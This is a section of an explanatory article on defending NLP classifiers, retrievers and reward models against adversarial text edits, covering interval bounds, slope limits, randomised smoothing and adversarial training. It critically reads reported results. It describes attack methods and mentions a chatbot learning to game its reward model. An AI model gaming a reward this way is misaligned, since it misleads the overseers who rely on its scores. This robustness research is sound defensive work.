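The lowest score in the calculated range is above zero, so the label must stay negative for all four versions of the review. The four real scores run only from 3 to 5. The calculated range is wider because it includes impossible mixtures, such as the first number of "dreadful" with the second number of "terrible".

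That slack can prevent a proof. If the formula ended in − 6 instead of − 4, the real scores would run from 1 to 3 and every version would still get the right label. But the calculated range would run from −1 to 5, so the method could not certify the review.

A real network has many layers, and the method passes the ranges through each in turn. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues train the model to reduce both its ordinary loss and the worst loss the ranges allow. The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network on long film reviews.

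| Training | No attack | Under the genetic attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted copies | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy against the worst permitted text lies between the last two columns. Those two figures are almost equal for the model trained with interval bounds, so the genetic attack missed few texts on which that model could be fooled. The training lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points. Its guarantee covers only replacements from a list of each word's eight nearest neighbours, with some further limits, so a synonym from another source may fall outside it.

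*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to use on BERT.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bounds to character substitutions in a character-based model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) is therefore too broad when it describes interval bounds as unsuitable for models that read characters or word fragments. Word fragments are probably harder to handle than characters, because one typo can change the number of tokens, and their positions then no longer match those in the original text.

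### Limiting slope and curvature

A method from June 2026 limits how quickly a model's output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend a 2025 method called the growth bound matrix. If a substitution changes the model's input from *x* to *x*′ and moves its *j*th number by δⱼ, their bound on the change in output *i* is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

*M* is an upper limit on the slope of the output, and *T* is an upper limit on its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Training penalizes large values of both. If the correct label's lead is larger than the biggest change in scores the bound allows, the substitution cannot change the label.

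The second term does not make this guarantee tighter. Suppose a model has one input number, a slope of at most 2 everywhere and a curvature of at most 4. If a substitution moves the input by 0.5, the formula allows the output to change by 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1.5. But the slope limit alone means the output can change by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the first term gives a tighter bound by itself. Penalising curvature may still make a model harder to attack in practice.

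The headline result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of questions sorted by topic. This figure is a convolutional network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, measured only on texts the network had already labelled correctly, and not the share of texts for which robustness was proved. The defence lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 72.6% to 63.3%, so the defended network withstood the attack on about 57% of all texts (90.7% of 63.3%).

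The comparison with older defences may also be uneven. For interval bounds on long film reviews, Bouri and colleagues list 76.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, which nearly matches the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all texts, including those the model got wrong before any attack. If the new method's 83.0% were also counted over all texts, it would be about 66%, which is worse than interval bounds on the same kind of network. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only changes that keep the text's length, so it does not cover deletions.

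### Covering several edits with random noise

In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the system returns the most common label. If 90% of the copies of a review are labelled negative, a small change to the review alters the pool of copies only slightly, so "negative" is still the most common label.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use this to certify four operations on words, each with its own kind of noise.

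| Operation | Random noise | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Swaps words for synonyms, choosing close ones more often | How far down the synonym lists the replacements lie, in total |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | How many places the words move, in total |
| Insertion | Shuffles the text and adds noise to the word vectors | Movement and the size of the change to the vectors |
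| Deletion | Shuffles the text and blanks out random words | Movement and the number of words deleted |

For reordering, the limit on total movement is

R = λ(p_A − p_B)

where λ is the size of the groups, p_A is the share of copies with the winning label and p_B is the share with the runner-up. With groups of 50 words and a vote of 90% to 10%, the label is safe as long as the words move fewer than 40 places in total.

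With the best noise setting for each case, Zhang and colleagues certified an average of 90.2% of texts, close to the undefended models' ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. That average does not require a large safe distance, and the share certified falls to zero as the required distance grows. Certifying one text took 100,000 noisy copies, and the result holds with 99.9% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. They used SAFER, an earlier smoothing method that certifies robustness only to substitutions, on texts that other kinds of attack had altered and that had all fooled undefended models. SAFER labelled 80.0% of the reordered texts correctly, 71.8% of those with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words. The figures for *Text-CRS* were 86.9%, 79.3% and 77.1%.

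SAFER's noise, which was designed to defend against synonym swaps, therefore also gave considerable protection against other word edits. However, the attackers had not searched for texts that would fool SAFER itself, and texts altered to fool one model often don't fool another. SAFER might do much worse against an attack aimed at it.

Zhang and colleagues say that their approach can extend to character-level and sentence-level attacks, but their experiments cover only words. A guarantee that deletions won't change a model's prediction can force an error. Deleting "not" from "The food was not good" changes the correct label, so a model certified to give the same label after any single deletion must get one of the two versions wrong.

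### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a model's training and assumes that later attacks will resemble them. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes methods that build the perturbation into one model's loss from methods that train a model on adversarial samples.

Researchers disagree about whether training on TextFooler's output protects a model even against TextFooler. Jin and colleagues reported that it did. Morris and colleagues used the attack to make 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film reviews, added them to the training data and retrained BERT from five random starting points. They found no significant change in robustness. Adding 825 examples from their stricter attack, TFAdjusted, made no significant difference either. Alzantot and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from training on examples from their own genetic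 attack.

Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to get a robust one, since results varied widely between starting points. If so, the five runs are better evidence. Training on TextFooler's examples also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, perhaps because some of the examples no longer matched their labels.

Misspellings are another case in which a defence failed against the class of attack it was meant to stop. Training on attacked reviews raised accuracy by only about one point when the attacker made one edit, and lowered it when the attacker made two. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the models learned the training examples well but could not cope with attacks on new words.

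Tamber and colleagues tested transfer between classes directly in February 2026. They trained retrievers, rerankers and reward models in five ways and attacked each with several kinds of edit:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip edits use gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- Vector training adds small harmful changes to the word vectors, which need not match any real word.
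- Insertion training adds unrelated sentences and, for search models, copies of the query.
- Paraphrase training teaches the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores.

The attackers also replaced words with suggestions from a masked language model, a technique that none of the training methods used. The table gives results for rerankers. In the three middle columns, a higher number means the attacker needed more steps on average to push an irrelevant passage to first place. The next column shows how often an inserted sentence raised a relevant passage's score, and the last shows ordinary search quality.

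| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip edits | Masked-model edits | Insertion succeeds | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip edits | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Vector changes | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 62.3 |
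| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Protection carried over between attacks that edit existing text. Training on simple edits helped against masked-model edits, but not against inserted sentences. Training on insertions made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits to existing text. These results fit the distinction between altering a text and adding to it better than the distinction between changing characters and changing words.

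Reward models were an exception. Training them on insertions raised the steps needed for simple edits from 98 to 163 and for masked-model edits from 49 to 74, a bigger gain than from vector training. The boundary between the two classes therefore depends partly on the model's task.

Combining adversarial training methods gave the broadest protection and barely changed ordinary performance, which rose slightly for retrievers and rerankers and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. Interval bounds had lowered accuracy by eight points, but they provide a proof of robustness, which adversarial training does not. Even after combined training, masked-model edits eventually succeeded against the rerankers 92.4% of the time, although the attackers had a very large budget of 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps.

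Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot in training can act like an attacker, because it may learn to produce poor answers that score well. In one comparison, a judge model rated the answers of the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model better 46.3% of the time and those of the chatbot trained with the less robust one better 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. The gain is small but statistically significant, and the chatbot's "attacks" were not designed to resemble those used to train the reward model.

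### Why free paraphrase has no comparable guarantee

A proof of robustness covers only a specified set of texts, which may not include paraphrases. Interval bounds cover texts made by replacing the word at each position with one from a list, but a paraphrase does not keep the same positions. Smoothing covers texts within a measured distance of the original, and a paraphrase can be much further away.

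A larger permitted distance would not solve this. Swapping "good" and "bad" in "The food was good, not bad" reverses the meaning, though it moves each word only two places, a total of four. The paraphrase of the restaurant review keeps the complaint but changes far more words and positions. A distance large enough to include such paraphrases would also include many texts that deserve the opposite label, so no accurate classifier could give every text within that distance the same label.

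The permitted set could instead be every text that a similarity model accepts. The proof would then have to cover texts the model wrongly accepts, and such models can score texts with nearly opposite meanings as almost identical. It would also have to cover far more texts than the combinations of a few synonyms.

A classifier may correctly label ten paraphrases of a review that a developer generates, yet mislabel another that an attacker writes. Training on paraphrases may help against such attacks, but Tamber and colleagues did not test this. They found that the training gave little protection against edits and insertions.
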